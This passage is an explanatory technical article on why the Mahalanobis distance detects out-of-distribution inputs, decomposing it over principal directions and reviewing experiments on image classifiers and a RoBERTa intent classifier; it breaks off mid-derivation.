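# Low-variance feature directions and the Mahalanobis distance in out-of-distribution detection

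## Mahalanobis distance as a sum over principal directions

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of telling whether an input to a trained model resembles the model's training data. Inputs that do are in-distribution (ID), and inputs from some other source are out-of-distribution (OOD). One common method measures how far a new input's features, the numbers a neural network computes for it, lie from the features of the training set. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which P. C. Mahalanobis introduced in 1936. It measures distance along each direction in standard deviations, so the same gap counts as larger along a direction where the training features vary little than along one where they vary a lot.

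The method works well on many image classifiers, and there are two competing explanations. The first is that the distance measures how well an input fits one of the classes. The second is that most of the signal comes from directions in which the training data vary little and which have little to do with the classes. If the second is right, a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data without class labels should detect out-of-distribution inputs about as well as one Gaussian per class.

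### Why a classifier needs a separate score

A classifier's last layer computes one raw score per class, called the logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their total, so the probabilities add up to one for any input. A network with ten classes therefore divides all its probability among those ten even when the picture shows something else. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) notes that a system that recognised such an input could call in a human, switch to a safe state, or decline to predict. Each of these responses requires a number that is generally higher for OOD inputs than for ID inputs, and a threshold above which the system rejects the input.

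A low maximum softmax probability, which a classifier already computes, can fail as a sign that an input is unfamiliar, as Lee et al. (2018) point out in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. The logit of class k is a linear function, wₖᵀz + bₖ, of the feature vector z, which contains the numbers the network computes in the layer just before the logits. Softmax probabilities depend only on differences between logits, and those differences keep growing as z moves away from the boundary between two classes. Confidence therefore approaches 100% far from the boundary, including in regions with no training inputs.

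Researchers judge OOD scores mostly by two measures, and the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) lists both among the usual ones for image tasks. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a random ID input. Chance gives 50% and a perfect detector reaches 100%. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the softmax-based detector ODIN, defines both measures the same way, except that its score is higher for ID inputs. Because AUROC averages over all thresholds and FPR95 uses only one, a detector can do well on AUROC and poorly on FPR95.

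### The score of Lee and colleagues

The 2018 recipe needs no retraining. Run the training set through the finished classifier and collect the feature vectors. Average them within each class to get the class means μₖ. Then subtract from every feature vector the mean of its own class, and compute a single covariance matrix C from all these differences. (A covariance matrix records how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together.) For a new input with feature vector z, compute for every class

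(z − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

and keep the smallest value. This is the squared class-conditional Mahalanobis distance, and a large value marks the input as OOD.

The reason that Lee and colleagues gave for one shared matrix comes from a piece of textbook algebra. Suppose the features of each class follow a Gaussian with its own mean and the common covariance C. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class k given z is proportional to πₖ, the share of class k in the data, times the Gaussian density of class k at z. The logarithm of that product, leaving out a constant, is

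−½ zᵀC⁻¹z + μₖᵀC⁻¹z − ½ μₖᵀC⁻¹μₖ + log πₖ

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels when we divide by the total over classes in Bayes' rule. The remaining terms are linear in z, with weight vector C⁻¹μₖ and a bias, which gives a softmax classifier. Lee and colleagues concluded that the features of a trained softmax classifier "might also follow the class-conditional Gaussian distribution".

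The caution was justified, because Gaussians with a shared covariance give rise to a softmax, but many other feature distributions are also compatible with a softmax layer. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, went further and called the assumption of shared-covariance Gaussians unreasonable. A softmax layer compares an input with a class by an inner product, so the features of each class tend to stretch out from the origin in a different direction, and classes stretched in different directions do not share a covariance. In support of this view, Müller and Hein (2025) found that in several networks trained on ImageNet, the lengths of the feature vectors varied far more within and between classes than shared-covariance Gaussians would allow.

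As an experimental check, Lee and colleagues (2018) classified test images by the nearest class mean in Mahalanobis distance and matched the softmax accuracy on three image datasets. This is decent evidence that the means and the covariance capture what separates the classes. It is much weaker evidence about OOD detection, because the OOD score includes the term zᵀC⁻¹z, which is the same for every class and so doesn't affect which class is nearest.

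The network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, has 512 features. The differences between its ten class weight vectors span at most nine dimensions, so z can move along at least 503 others without changing any class probability. Movement along any of these still changes the Mahalanobis distance.

The bare score detected OOD data reasonably well. In the 2018 test with CIFAR-10 as ID data and photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset) as OOD data, it reached an AUROC of 93.92%, against 89.88% for the largest softmax probability. Despite the high AUROC, its FPR95 was 45.49%, so it still accepted nearly half of the house numbers as ID. Two additions, a small perturbation of the input and a combination of scores from several layers, brought the AUROC to 99.14% and the FPR95 to 3.58%. But Lee and colleagues tuned these additions on 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD images. When they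 tuned on adversarial images instead (ID images with small changes designed to fool the classifier), the AUROC fell to 95.5%. According to Müller and Hein, the field now uses only the features just before the logits. They found in 2025 that the score on those features is among the best for some pretrained networks and fails for others.

### From the matrix to the sum

It is hard to see from the matrix formula which directions matter, so we decompose the covariance C. Because C is symmetric, it has a full set of orthonormal eigenvectors u₁, u₂, …. These are the principal directions of the ID features, and the eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance of the features along uᵢ. By convention, λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue.

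Collect the eigenvectors as the columns of a matrix U and the eigenvalues on the diagonal of a matrix Λ. Then C = UΛUᵀ, and because the columns of U are orthonormal, C⁻¹ = UΛ⁻¹Uᵀ. Substituting this into the distance gives

(z − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ) = (Uᵀ(z − μ))ᵀ Λ⁻¹ (Uᵀ(z − μ)) = Σᵢ yᵢ²/λᵢ

where yᵢ = uᵢᵀ(z − μ) is the deviation from the mean along direction i. Since √λᵢ is the standard deviation along that direction, each term is a squared number of standard deviations, a reading that Oursland (2024) spells out in *Interpreting Neural Networks through Mahalanobis Distance*, a purely theoretical paper. Dividing every yᵢ by √λᵢ is known as whitening. Whitened ID data have variance one in every direction, and the Mahalanobis distance is the ordinary distance between whitened points.

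The same algebra holds for two choices of μ and C. The class-conditional distance uses the nearest class mean and the shared covariance. The single-Gaussian Mahalanobis distance uses the mean and covariance of all features, without labels. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) gives both and calls the second "marginal". The two covariance matrices have different principal directions and eigenvalues.

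Over the training set, yᵢ² averages λᵢ by the definition of variance, so each term yᵢ²/λᵢ averages exactly one (in the class-conditional case, if deviations are measured from the mean of the input's own class). With 512 features the sum averages 512, and each direction contributes equally on average. The weight 1/λᵢ therefore does not by itself make low-variance directions dominate. They dominate only for inputs whose deviations along them are large relative to those in the training data, and whether OOD inputs have such deviations is an empirical question.

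In *Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments*, Tonini, Vandin and colleagues (2024) split the sum into one part for the leading directions, which explain nearly all the variance, and one for the rest. They argue that as the explained share approaches 100%, the whole distance tends to the second part. This is true for an input whose deviation in the remaining directions stays fixed while the variance there shrinks, because the second part then grows without limit. It is not true for an ordinary input, whose deviations shrink along with the variance. Each term in its sum still averages one, so the leading directions keep their share.

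Their application also shows a practical problem with the smallest eigenvalues. They had 119 sensor readings from a paper machine, many nearly redundant, so the smallest eigenvalues were close to zero and the inverse became unreliable. Before computing any distance, they removed redundant variables one by one, which also removed most of the directions with the least variance. Small eigenvalues are hard to estimate in any case, and an estimate of half the true value doubles that direction's term in the sum.

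The formula is undefined when a direction has exactly zero variance. *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers* (2026) takes the strict reading, in which the Gaussian assigns zero density to any point that deviates along that direction, so the distance is infinite. A common workaround is the pseudoinverse, which sums over only the positive eigenvalues. The weight then grows without bound as λᵢ approaches zero, but is zero when λᵢ equals zero. Two programs can therefore treat the same direction as decisive or irrelevant, depending on which side of each program's numerical cutoff its eigenvalue falls.

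### One sum, several sets of weights

Other distance scores have the same structure. Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Anomaly Scores for Efficient and Accurate Anomaly Detection*, write a whole family of them as

score(z) = Σᵢ aᵢ yᵢ²

where only the weights aᵢ change from one method to the next. With every weight equal to 1 the sum is the squared Euclidean distance, since rotating the axes to the principal directions leaves lengths alone. Mahalanobis distance has weights 1/λᵢ. Reconstruction error starts from the principal subspace, the space spanned by the directions with the largest variance. The part of the feature vector outside that subspace is the residual, and the error is the residual's length. Its square is the same sum again, with weight 0 for the directions inside the subspace and 1 for all the others.

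Suppose three directions have variances 100, 1 and 0.01, and an input deviates from the mean along them by 10, 1 and 0.5. Suppose also that the principal subspace contains only the first direction.

| | Direction 1 | Direction 2 | Direction 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance λᵢ | 100 | 1 | 0.01 | |
| Deviation yᵢ | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | |
| Squared Euclidean distance (weights 1, 1, 1) | 100 | 1 | 0.25 | 101.25 |
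| Squared reconstruction error (weights 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance (weights 0.01, 1, 100) | 1 | 1 | 25 | 27 |

The third direction supplies about 0.25% of the squared Euclidean distance and about 93% of the squared Mahalanobis distance. A typical ID input that lies one standard deviation out in every direction, with deviations 10, 1 and 0.1, has nearly the same squared Euclidean distance, 101.01, but a squared Mahalanobis distance of 3 instead of 27. Reconstruction error is 1.01 for the ID input and 1.25 for the other. It separates the two inputs more than Euclidean distance does but less than Mahalanobis distance does, because it excludes the high-variance first direction but does not magnify the low-variance third one.

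Giving more weight to low-variance directions can understate large deviations in high-variance ones. An input with deviations 30, 1 and 0.1 is three standard deviations out along the first direction and ordinary elsewhere. Its squared Euclidean distance is 901.01, the largest of the three inputs. Its Mahalanobis sum is only 11, well below the 27 of the input that moved by half a unit in the low-variance direction. Its reconstruction error is the same as that of the ordinary input, so a detector that uses only the residual would miss it. The best weighting depends on the directions in which OOD inputs deviate.

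Weightings other than these three are also possible. Pasarkar and Dieng derive their own score from how much a data point adds to the diversity of a dataset. Its weights are proportional to λᵢ^(q−1), for a setting q between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, the ranking becomes that of the Mahalanobis distance (for features with the mean subtracted). At q = 0.5 the weights are proportional to 1/√λᵢ, and the three terms of the example become 10, 1 and 2.5. Pasarkar and Dieng set q from the data. When one direction holds most of the variance, as in text features from the language model BERT, q is small and the low-variance directions get more weight.

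In their benchmark of 20 pairings of a dataset with a pretrained network, this score had an average rank of 2.35 among twelve methods, compared with 3.80 for a Mahalanobis distance to automatically fitted clusters. The gap is only weak evidence that 1/λᵢ is too steep, because the two methods differ in more than their weights and the task was to find anomalies inside an unlabelled dataset without a clean training set.

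### The puzzle

The single-Gaussian Mahalanobis distance gives the largest weights to the directions with the least feature variance, and these directions seem unpromising for telling classes apart. The total variance along a direction is the sum of the variance of inputs around their own class means and the variance of the class means themselves. If the total is tiny, the class means must lie close together along that direction.

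This is only a presumption, because two class means 0.1 apart still separate their classes well if inputs stray from them by just 0.01. The presumption is weaker still for the shared covariance of the class-conditional distance, because that matrix leaves out the spread of the means. A direction in which inputs stay close to their class mean while the means lie far apart has low variance in that matrix, yet it is the best direction for telling the classes apart.

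Which directions have low variance also depends on the coordinates. Multiplying the third coordinate of the example by 100 raises its variance to 100 and its deviation to 50. Its Mahalanobis term is still 25, but the direction now ties for the largest variance. Any invertible linear change of the features preserves the total distance but can change which directions have high or low variance. Whether the signal lies in low-variance directions therefore depends on the features that trained networks produce, and only experiments on such networks can settle it.

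Kamoi and Kobayashi proposed in 2020 that OOD detection and classification draw on different information in the features. They tested this directly by keeping only some terms of the sum, which gives a partial Mahalanobis distance, and measuring how much detection performance remained. Janiak and colleagues found in 2026 that low-variance directions carry most of the signal in some pretrained networks, though the pattern varies a good deal between networks.

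## CIFAR-10 image classifier: splitting the distance by variance

In 2020, Kamoi and Kobayashi used the partial Mahalanobis distance to find out which directions of an ordinary image classifier detect OOD inputs.

They first illustrated their objection to a shared covariance matrix with a small network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They limited the layer before the logits to two features so that they could plot every image as a point. The points for each digit formed a streak with its own direction, so a single ellipse shared by all ten digits fits few of the streaks. With Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, as OOD data, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 80.78% in this 2020 test, slightly below the 82.88% of Euclidean distance.

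On networks with hundreds of features, however, the Mahalanobis distance had clearly beaten the Euclidean distance, so Kamoi and Kobayashi suspected that high dimension was part of the explanation. A network with only two features may need both to tell the classes apart, but a network with 512 features and ten classes needs only a few directions, which hold almost all the variance of the training data. They hypothesized that the remaining directions, which have little variance and little use in classification, contribute strongly to detection.

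### Nine directions and the other 503

The main experiment used a ResNet, a common type of image network, trained on CIFAR-10. Each training feature vector had its class mean subtracted, and the principal directions were computed from the results. The first nine of the 512 directions accounted for almost all of the variance.

Next they compared CIFAR-10 test images with SVHN images of house numbers. The detector has no label for a new image, so they subtracted the class mean nearest to it in Mahalanobis distance. The SVHN features varied more than the CIFAR-10 features along the first 30 directions, as one would expect of pictures from another source. The SVHN features also varied more along directions 370 to 420, where the training data hardly vary.

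The partial Mahalanobis distance turns this observation into a detector. For a chosen set S of directions it is

Σᵢ∈S yᵢ²/λᵢ

with the same deviations yᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ as the full distance. Kamoi and Kobayashi computed it for directions 1 to 9 and for directions 10 to 512. They also fitted a single Gaussian to all the features without labels, and removed the first nine directions from that distance too. These are the 2020 results with SVHN as OOD data:

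| Score | Directions | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Class-conditional Mahalanobis | 1–512 | 93.92 |
| Class-conditional Mahalanobis | 10–512 | 94.05 |
| Class-conditional Mahalanobis | 1–9 | 88.09 |
| Single-Gaussian Mahalanobis | 1–512 | 93.92 |
| Single-Gaussian Mahalanobis | 10–512 | 93.94 |
| Euclidean | 1–512 | 89.33 |

The 503 low-variance directions alone detected out-of-distribution images as well as the full Mahalanobis distance. The nine high-variance directions did about as well as the Euclidean distance, which also depends mostly on high-variance directions. Kamoi and Kobayashi concluded that the low-variance directions contain information "critical for anomaly detection", and that the Mahalanobis distance outperforms the Euclidean distance because it is sensitive to them.

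Only the AUROC figures for these scores are usable. Kamoi and Kobayashi also report that the full class-conditional distance rejects 91.60% of house numbers when the threshold accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images. A detector with that threshold would correctly classify at least 91.60% of all images as CIFAR-10 or not, yet they report 89.13% as its best accuracy at any threshold. Lee and colleagues had measured a rejection rate of about 54.5% for the same score in 2018.

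### The same directions as a classifier

In 2020, Kamoi and Kobayashi tested whether the low-variance directions help with the network's original task by training a logistic regression, a linear classifier, on selected principal components of the features. It classified 94.11% of images correctly with all 512 components, 94.05% with the first nine, and only 20.48% with components 10 to 512. Random guessing would give 10%.

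It is natural to split the distance after the first nine principal directions because the means of ten classes span at most nine dimensions. Training pushes these means far apart, so the directions that join them have most of the variance. The class means had to stay in the features for this test, since subtracting them would have removed what the classifier needs. The principal directions are therefore those of the single Gaussian, and the first nine may differ from the first nine of the class-centred features.

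This makes the single Gaussian on directions 10 to 512 the most informative row of the table. Its AUROC was 93.94%, while a linear classifier using the same 503 directions was right about one time in five. So detecting house numbers, at least, does not require the information that separates the classes. The number of directions does not affect this conclusion, because both tests use the same ones.

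Kamoi and Kobayashi took this to explain why the Mahalanobis distance could outperform ODIN, a softmax-based detector that uses only classification information. If the two use different information, combining them should work better than using either alone. In a revised version of their paper, also from 2020, they combined the two, and detection improved overall, though adding ODIN made it worse in some tests. The improvement is weak evidence for their hypothesis, since combining any two scores that make different mistakes can improve detection.

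### More networks and more datasets

The experiments so far involve one network and one OOD dataset. Kamoi and Kobayashi ran a wider comparison using the full method of Lee and colleagues, including the perturbed input and the scores from several layers. They trained ResNet and DenseNet on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN, and tested each network against three OOD datasets.

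When the recipe was tuned on images from the OOD dataset itself, the AUROCs of the class-conditional and single-Gaussian versions differed by at most 0.8 points in each of these 18 pairings from 2020. Every AUROC was above 96%, which left little room for a difference.

A user who already had samples of the OOD data would have little need for a detector of this kind, so it is more realistic to test the detector on an OOD source that was not used to tune it. Kamoi and Kobayashi approximated this by tuning on adversarial images made from the ID data. The two scores then gave different results, with each higher in some cases. The table gives some of these 2020 results (AUROC, %). TinyImageNet contains pictures of objects, and LSUN contains pictures of scenes.

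| Network and ID data | OOD data | Class-conditional | Single Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.7 | 96.6 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 98.9 | 98.3 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 99.3 | 98.9 |
| DenseNet, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.5 | 94.2 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 85.8 | 88.0 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 66.4 | 76.1 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 52.8 | 66.2 |

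The single Gaussian did slightly worse than the class-conditional detector on the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, and worse still on the DenseNet trained on SVHN. It did better by up to 13.4 points on the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, but that result reflects tuning more than the choice of Gaussian. On this ResNet, the class-conditional detector scored 52.8% against LSUN when tuned on adversarial images and 98.2% when tuned on LSUN images. The settings chosen on adversarial images worked badly for LSUN, though somewhat less badly with the single Gaussian.

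The input perturbation also works differently from its counterpart in ODIN. It shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the Mahalanobis distance. A very small shift lowers the distance of OOD images more than that of ID images, which makes the two harder to separate. With a larger shift, the features overshoot the minimum, and the distance of the house-number images rises much faster than that of the CIFAR-10 images. In 2020, a well-chosen shift raised the AUROC for the CIFAR-10 ResNet from 98.37% to 99.14%. For several other pairings, no size of shift helped much.

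On adversarial images, the single Gaussian matched the class-conditional distance in most of the 2020 tests. It fell furthest behind on one type of attack against the CIFAR-100 ResNet, where it scored 69.8% and the class-conditional distance scored 81.9%, so class information may help somewhat there.

In 2020, Kamoi and Kobayashi also tested networks that are not classifiers, including an autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct images without labels. With MNIST as training data and Fashion-MNIST as OOD data, the full distance from a single Gaussian reached 99.55%. The low-variance directions, 20 to 128, gave 99.48% alone, while the first 20 directions gave 97.85% and Euclidean distance gave 97.05%. As on the CIFAR-10 classifier, the full distance and its low-variance part both beat the high-variance part and the Euclidean distance, so the effect does not require a softmax layer.

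It did not carry over to metric learning, in which a network learns to place images of the same class close together. In a 2020 test with handwritten characters from many alphabets as ID data and ordinary handwritten letters as OOD data, Euclidean distance did better than Mahalanobis distance on both metric-learning networks (84.71% to 80.34% and 72.43% to 57.47%). On an ordinary classifier of the same architecture, Mahalanobis distance did better (80.65% to 47.48%). With bird photographs as ID data, Mahalanobis distance did better on all networks, but no AUROC exceeded 68%. These results justify Kamoi and Kobayashi's advice to be cautious with new architectures.

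### Low variance or large number

The split after the ninth direction separates high-variance directions from low-variance ones, but the two groups also differ in size, with nine directions in the first and 503 in the second. Either difference could explain the AUROC figures.

The full distance has an AUROC of 93.92%, nearly the same as the 94.05% for directions 10 to 512. Each of the 512 terms averages one for ID inputs, so removing the first nine lowers an ordinary input's score by under 2%. Kamoi and Kobayashi would probably have found about the same AUROC if they had removed any other nine directions, even the nine with the least variance, unless OOD inputs deviated enormously along them.

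The gap between 94.05% for the 503 directions and 88.09% for the nine is also hard to interpret, because adding up many weak signals can give a strong one. Suppose the directions are independent and Gaussian, and that OOD inputs have 1.2 times the energy of ID inputs along every one of them, where energy means the average squared deviation. For ID inputs each term yᵢ²/λᵢ has mean 1 and variance 2. A sum over n directions then has mean n and standard deviation √(2n). For OOD inputs the mean is 1.2n, so the distance between the two means, in ID standard deviations, is

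0.2n / √(2n) = 0.2 √(n/2)

| Number of directions | ID mean | ID standard deviation | OOD mean | Gap in ID standard deviations | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 4.2 | 10.8 | 0.4 | about 60% |
| 503 | 503 | 31.7 | 603.6 | 3.2 | about 98% |

The eigenvalues drop out of the calculation, so in this example a low-variance direction is exactly as informative as a high-variance one. Detection is still far better with the 503 low-variance directions together than with the nine others. The assumption of extra energy in every direction is plausible, because the SVHN features varied more than the CIFAR-10 features in both the highest- and lowest-variance directions.

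Working backwards with the same kind of model suggests that the low-variance directions did better largely because there were more of them. If the scores are roughly Gaussian with equal spread, the AUROC of 88.09% for the nine high-variance directions corresponds to a gap of about 1.7 standard deviations between the mean scores, and the 94.05% for the 503 low-variance directions to about 2.2. If each of the 503 directions held as much signal as each of the nine, the gap would grow by a factor of √(503/9), to more than 12 standard deviations, and detection would be almost perfect. So either the average low-variance direction held much less signal than the average high-variance one, or the 503 directions largely repeated one another. The second is quite plausible, since real features are not independent. For instance, an image with an unusually long feature vector deviates along many directions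 at once.

A fair control would compare equal numbers of directions, such as the nine highest-variance directions against the nine lowest and against many random sets of nine drawn from the other 503, and then repeat this for other set sizes. If low variance matters in itself, the low-variance sets should detect OOD inputs better. One could also divide OOD energy by ID energy along each direction and compare the averages of these ratios. Kamoi and Kobayashi reported neither comparison. They also tried only one split on the CIFAR-10 network, and nothing in their hypothesis implies a split at nine for class-centred features.

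### Attempts at the control

Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2021), in *Data Invariants to Understand Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, gave the idea a theoretical basis that does not involve classes. They looked for invariants, functions of the features that equal zero on every training image. Real data are noisy, so they settled for functions whose average squared value on the training set is as small as possible.

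If each function is linear with slope one, and the slopes are all at right angles to one another, the best function measures the deviation along the principal direction with the smallest eigenvalue. The next best uses the second smallest, and so on. Each function's average squared value over the training images is the eigenvalue of its direction. A new image's score is the sum of the functions' squared values, each divided by its training average, and this sum is the squared Mahalanobis distance. On this account, a low-variance direction is useful because it captures something that nearly all training images have in common.

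In 2021, Doorenbos and colleagues ran experiments on four pairs of datasets, using a network pretrained on ImageNet and one Gaussian per layer. They built up the score by adding directions in order of variance, starting from either the lowest or the highest. When they started from the lowest, the AUROC levelled off once the directions used held as little as 3% of the variance. When they started from the highest, it took over 80%. These results show that directions holding very little of the variance are enough, but leave open whether a few directions would be enough. In one of the datasets, a single direction of the first layer held almost 40% of the variance, while the last 3% may be spread over hundreds of directions.

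House numbers are also easy OOD data for a network trained on photographs of animals and vehicles. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021), Ren, Fort and colleagues used a harder pairing, with CIFAR-100 as ID data and the similar-looking CIFAR-10 as OOD data. They trained a Wide ResNet and computed the class-conditional partial distance for every possible cut, from both ends.

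As directions were added from highest variance to lowest, the AUROC rose to a peak of 79.72% at 76 directions, then fell to 74.98% for the full distance. Removing directions from the high-variance end instead lowered the AUROC from 74.98%, so the 76 highest-variance directions beat every set built from the low-variance end, even sets several times larger. The claim that low-variance directions carry the signal was therefore false on this pairing in 2021. The single-Gaussian distance scored 52.88%, close to chance.

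Ren and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images lay farther out than CIFAR-100 images along the top 120 directions and at about the same distance along the rest. They conjectured that the top directions distinguish between kinds of object and that the others are common to both datasets. They also used a simulation in 1,024 dimensions to show that directions without any signal still add noise. The OOD points were eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean along one direction and matched the in-distribution points along the other 1,023. That one direction separates the two groups perfectly, but the AUROC of the full distance was only 83.13%, because eight standard deviations add 64 to the squared distance while the sum of the 1,023 uninformative terms has a standard deviation of about 45. Using many directions therefore hurts detection when most hold no signal, although it helps when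 each holds a little.

To address this, they proposed the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the single-Gaussian distance from the class-conditional one so that terms common to both nearly cancel. It raised the AUROC to 81.08% on the same 2021 pairing. However, the problem does not occur in every model. On a vision transformer they had fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the ordinary class-conditional distance reached 94.42% and the relative version 93.09%.

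The most direct comparison between equal numbers of directions comes from a different task, finding manufacturing defects in photographs of industrial products. In *Gaussian Image Anomaly Detection with Greedy Eigencomponent Selection*, Gula and Bertoldo (2023) used features from a network pretrained on ImageNet. For every k, they compared the k highest-variance directions, the k lowest-variance directions and k directions picked one at a time, each time adding whichever raised the AUROC most. About 30 to 40 directions picked this way generally gave a higher AUROC than either variance ordering did at any k. For seven of the 15 product categories, fewer than ten picked directions gave nearly perfect detection.

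Using the test defects to pick directions is a kind of cheating, as Gula and Bertoldo acknowledged. With hundreds of candidate directions and about 115 test images per category, some combination is likely to do well by luck, and their choices generalized poorly to defects they had not used for the selection. Their 2023 result is thus reasonable evidence that variance is a poor guide to which directions detect defects, but it does not provide a better one.

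More recent results are mixed. In *MaRS* (2026), a detection method tested on medical images, the ratio of OOD to ID energy per direction was on average 1.64 times larger among low-variance directions than among high-variance ones. Because the ratio is per direction, the number of low-variance directions cannot explain the difference. Janiak and colleagues compared the first K directions with the last K and found that the pattern varied between pretrained networks. In *Dimensionality Reduction for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Image Segmentation* (2023), the two highest-variance directions alone gave an AUROC of 90%.

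Some current methods discard the low-variance directions. In *ReMaD* (2026), a Mahalanobis detector that needs no tuning on OOD data, the recommended setting for many datasets keeps the directions that together hold 99% of the variance and drops the rest as noise. In the 2020 CIFAR-10 network, nine directions held almost all the variance, so a rule like this could remove most of the other 503. The distance computed from those nine alone was about six points worse at detecting house numbers than the full distance.

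## Text intent classifier: one Gaussian or one per class

A voice assistant or chatbot classifies each user request by intent, such as setting an alarm, and each intent it supports is a class. Users also make requests that fit none of these intents, and a detector should flag them before the system acts on the nearest intent. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, tested the Mahalanobis distance on this task with one Gaussian per intent and with a single Gaussian for all intents.

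Their best results came from transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. They took models pretrained on general text, chiefly RoBERTa, fine-tuned each one (trained it further) to classify the intents of one dataset, and computed distances on the resulting features.

They used three datasets. CLINC150 has 150 intents and about 15,000 training utterances, and its OOD utterances ask for actions that no intent covers. ROSTD has 12 intents, which can be merged into three, and its OOD utterances are mostly subjective, vague or over-emotional remarks. SNIPS has seven intents and no OOD utterances, so Podolskiy and colleagues treated randomly chosen intents as OOD and averaged over the different choices. These are their 2021 results for RoBERTa with the largest softmax probability and with the class-conditional Mahalanobis distance:

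| Dataset | Softmax AUROC (%) | Mahalanobis AUROC (%) | Softmax FPR95 (%) | Mahalanobis FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 97.1 | 98.4 | 12.5 | 7.3 |
| ROSTD, 12 intents | 99.3 | 99.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| ROSTD, 3 intents | 99.2 | 99.8 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| SNIPS | 95.3 | 97.6 | 18.2 | 11.2 |

The Mahalanobis distance did better in every comparison, though on SNIPS the gap was about as large as the variation between runs. The advantage depends on the features. In 2021, with a small convolutional network in place of RoBERTa, the Mahalanobis distance scored 87.1% on SNIPS, compared with 93.7% for the same network's softmax probability.

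The remaining errors were mostly near-OOD. For example, CLINC150 has an intent for sending a text message, and the detector accepted a request to read a friend's text message. Other errors came from the labels. The dataset has a weather intent but marks at least one ordinary question about the weather as OOD.

### Four variants and the Euclidean distance

Podolskiy and colleagues then compared the Euclidean distance with the class-conditional distance, the single-Gaussian distance, and a partial version of each of those two. The partial versions rank the components from most to least variance and sum from the one whose rank equals the number of classes. On CLINC150, which has 150 classes, they skip the 149 directions with the most variance. In these 2021 tests, all four Mahalanobis variants beat the Euclidean distance by a wide margin and differed little from one another.

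They also reduced the CLINC150 training set in steps. The partial and single-Gaussian variants were more stable than the full class-conditional distance, and the single Gaussian degraded least as data was removed.

One would expect this, because the per-class method must estimate 150 means and the single Gaussian only one. The full training set has about 100 utterances per intent, so a tenth of it leaves about ten for each class mean, while the single Gaussian estimates its mean from all 1,500. The covariance matrix also matters when data are very scarce. A matrix computed from N utterances in 150 classes, with each utterance centred on its class mean, has rank at most N − 150. Since RoBERTa has 768 features, inverting this matrix requires at least 918 utterances, while the single Gaussian's covariance matrix requires at least 769.

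They attribute the good results to the geometry of the features. In the fine-tuned RoBERTa, the class means were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0 on CLINC150, and their lengths varied by about 1%. Utterances lay close to their own class mean, with an average cosine of 0.96. In the convolutional network, the class means had an average cosine of 0.35 and their lengths varied by about 6%. Müller and Hein later identified variation in the length of feature vectors as a strong confounder that degrades Mahalanobis detectors. The nearly constant lengths of RoBERTa's class means fit that finding, although they are only a rough guide to the lengths of individual feature vectors.

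Podolskiy and colleagues reasoned that ID data fill only about as many dimensions as there are classes, so the later terms yᵢ²/λᵢ should be small for ID utterances and large for OOD ones. But the later terms are not small for ID utterances, because every term averages one over the ID data, however small the variance λᵢ. They help detect OOD utterances only if those utterances deviate more than ID ones relative to that small variance.

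They plotted the terms for every test utterance, and in the fine-tuned RoBERTa the later terms of OOD utterances stood out. The untuned RoBERTa and the convolutional network did not show this pattern. The paper's text and the caption disagree about whether the OOD terms are larger or smaller than the ID ones. The OOD terms must be larger on the whole, because the partial distances sum only these terms and would not have worked otherwise.

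### The directions on which both Gaussians agree

The close match between one Gaussian and 150 follows partly from algebra. Suppose there are K classes and d features. Let W be the within-class covariance, which is the shared matrix in the class-conditional distance, and let T be the total covariance, which the single Gaussian uses. The deviation of a feature vector z in class k from the overall mean μ splits into two parts:

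z − μ = (z − μₖ) + (μₖ − μ)

Multiply this out and average over the training set. The cross terms vanish, because deviations from a class mean add up to zero within the class. What remains is

T = W + B, where B = Σₖ πₖ (μₖ − μ)(μₖ − μ)ᵀ

and πₖ is the share of class k in the data. B is the between-class covariance. It is built from K vectors μₖ − μ, and these vectors, weighted by πₖ, add up to zero. At most K − 1 of them are therefore independent, so B has rank at most K − 1.

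Next, we whiten the features by multiplying z − μ by W^(−1/2). The within-class covariance becomes the identity matrix, and the between-class covariance becomes W^(−1/2) B W^(−1/2), which is symmetric and has the same rank as B. We then rotate the axes to the eigenvectors of this matrix. A rotation leaves the identity matrix unchanged, so both covariances are now diagonal.

Call the new coordinates t₁, …, t_d. Along coordinate j the within-class variance is 1, the between-class variance is some number βⱼ, and the total variance is 1 + βⱼ. At most K − 1 of the βⱼ are above zero. With mₖⱼ for the position of class mean k along coordinate j, the two squared distances are

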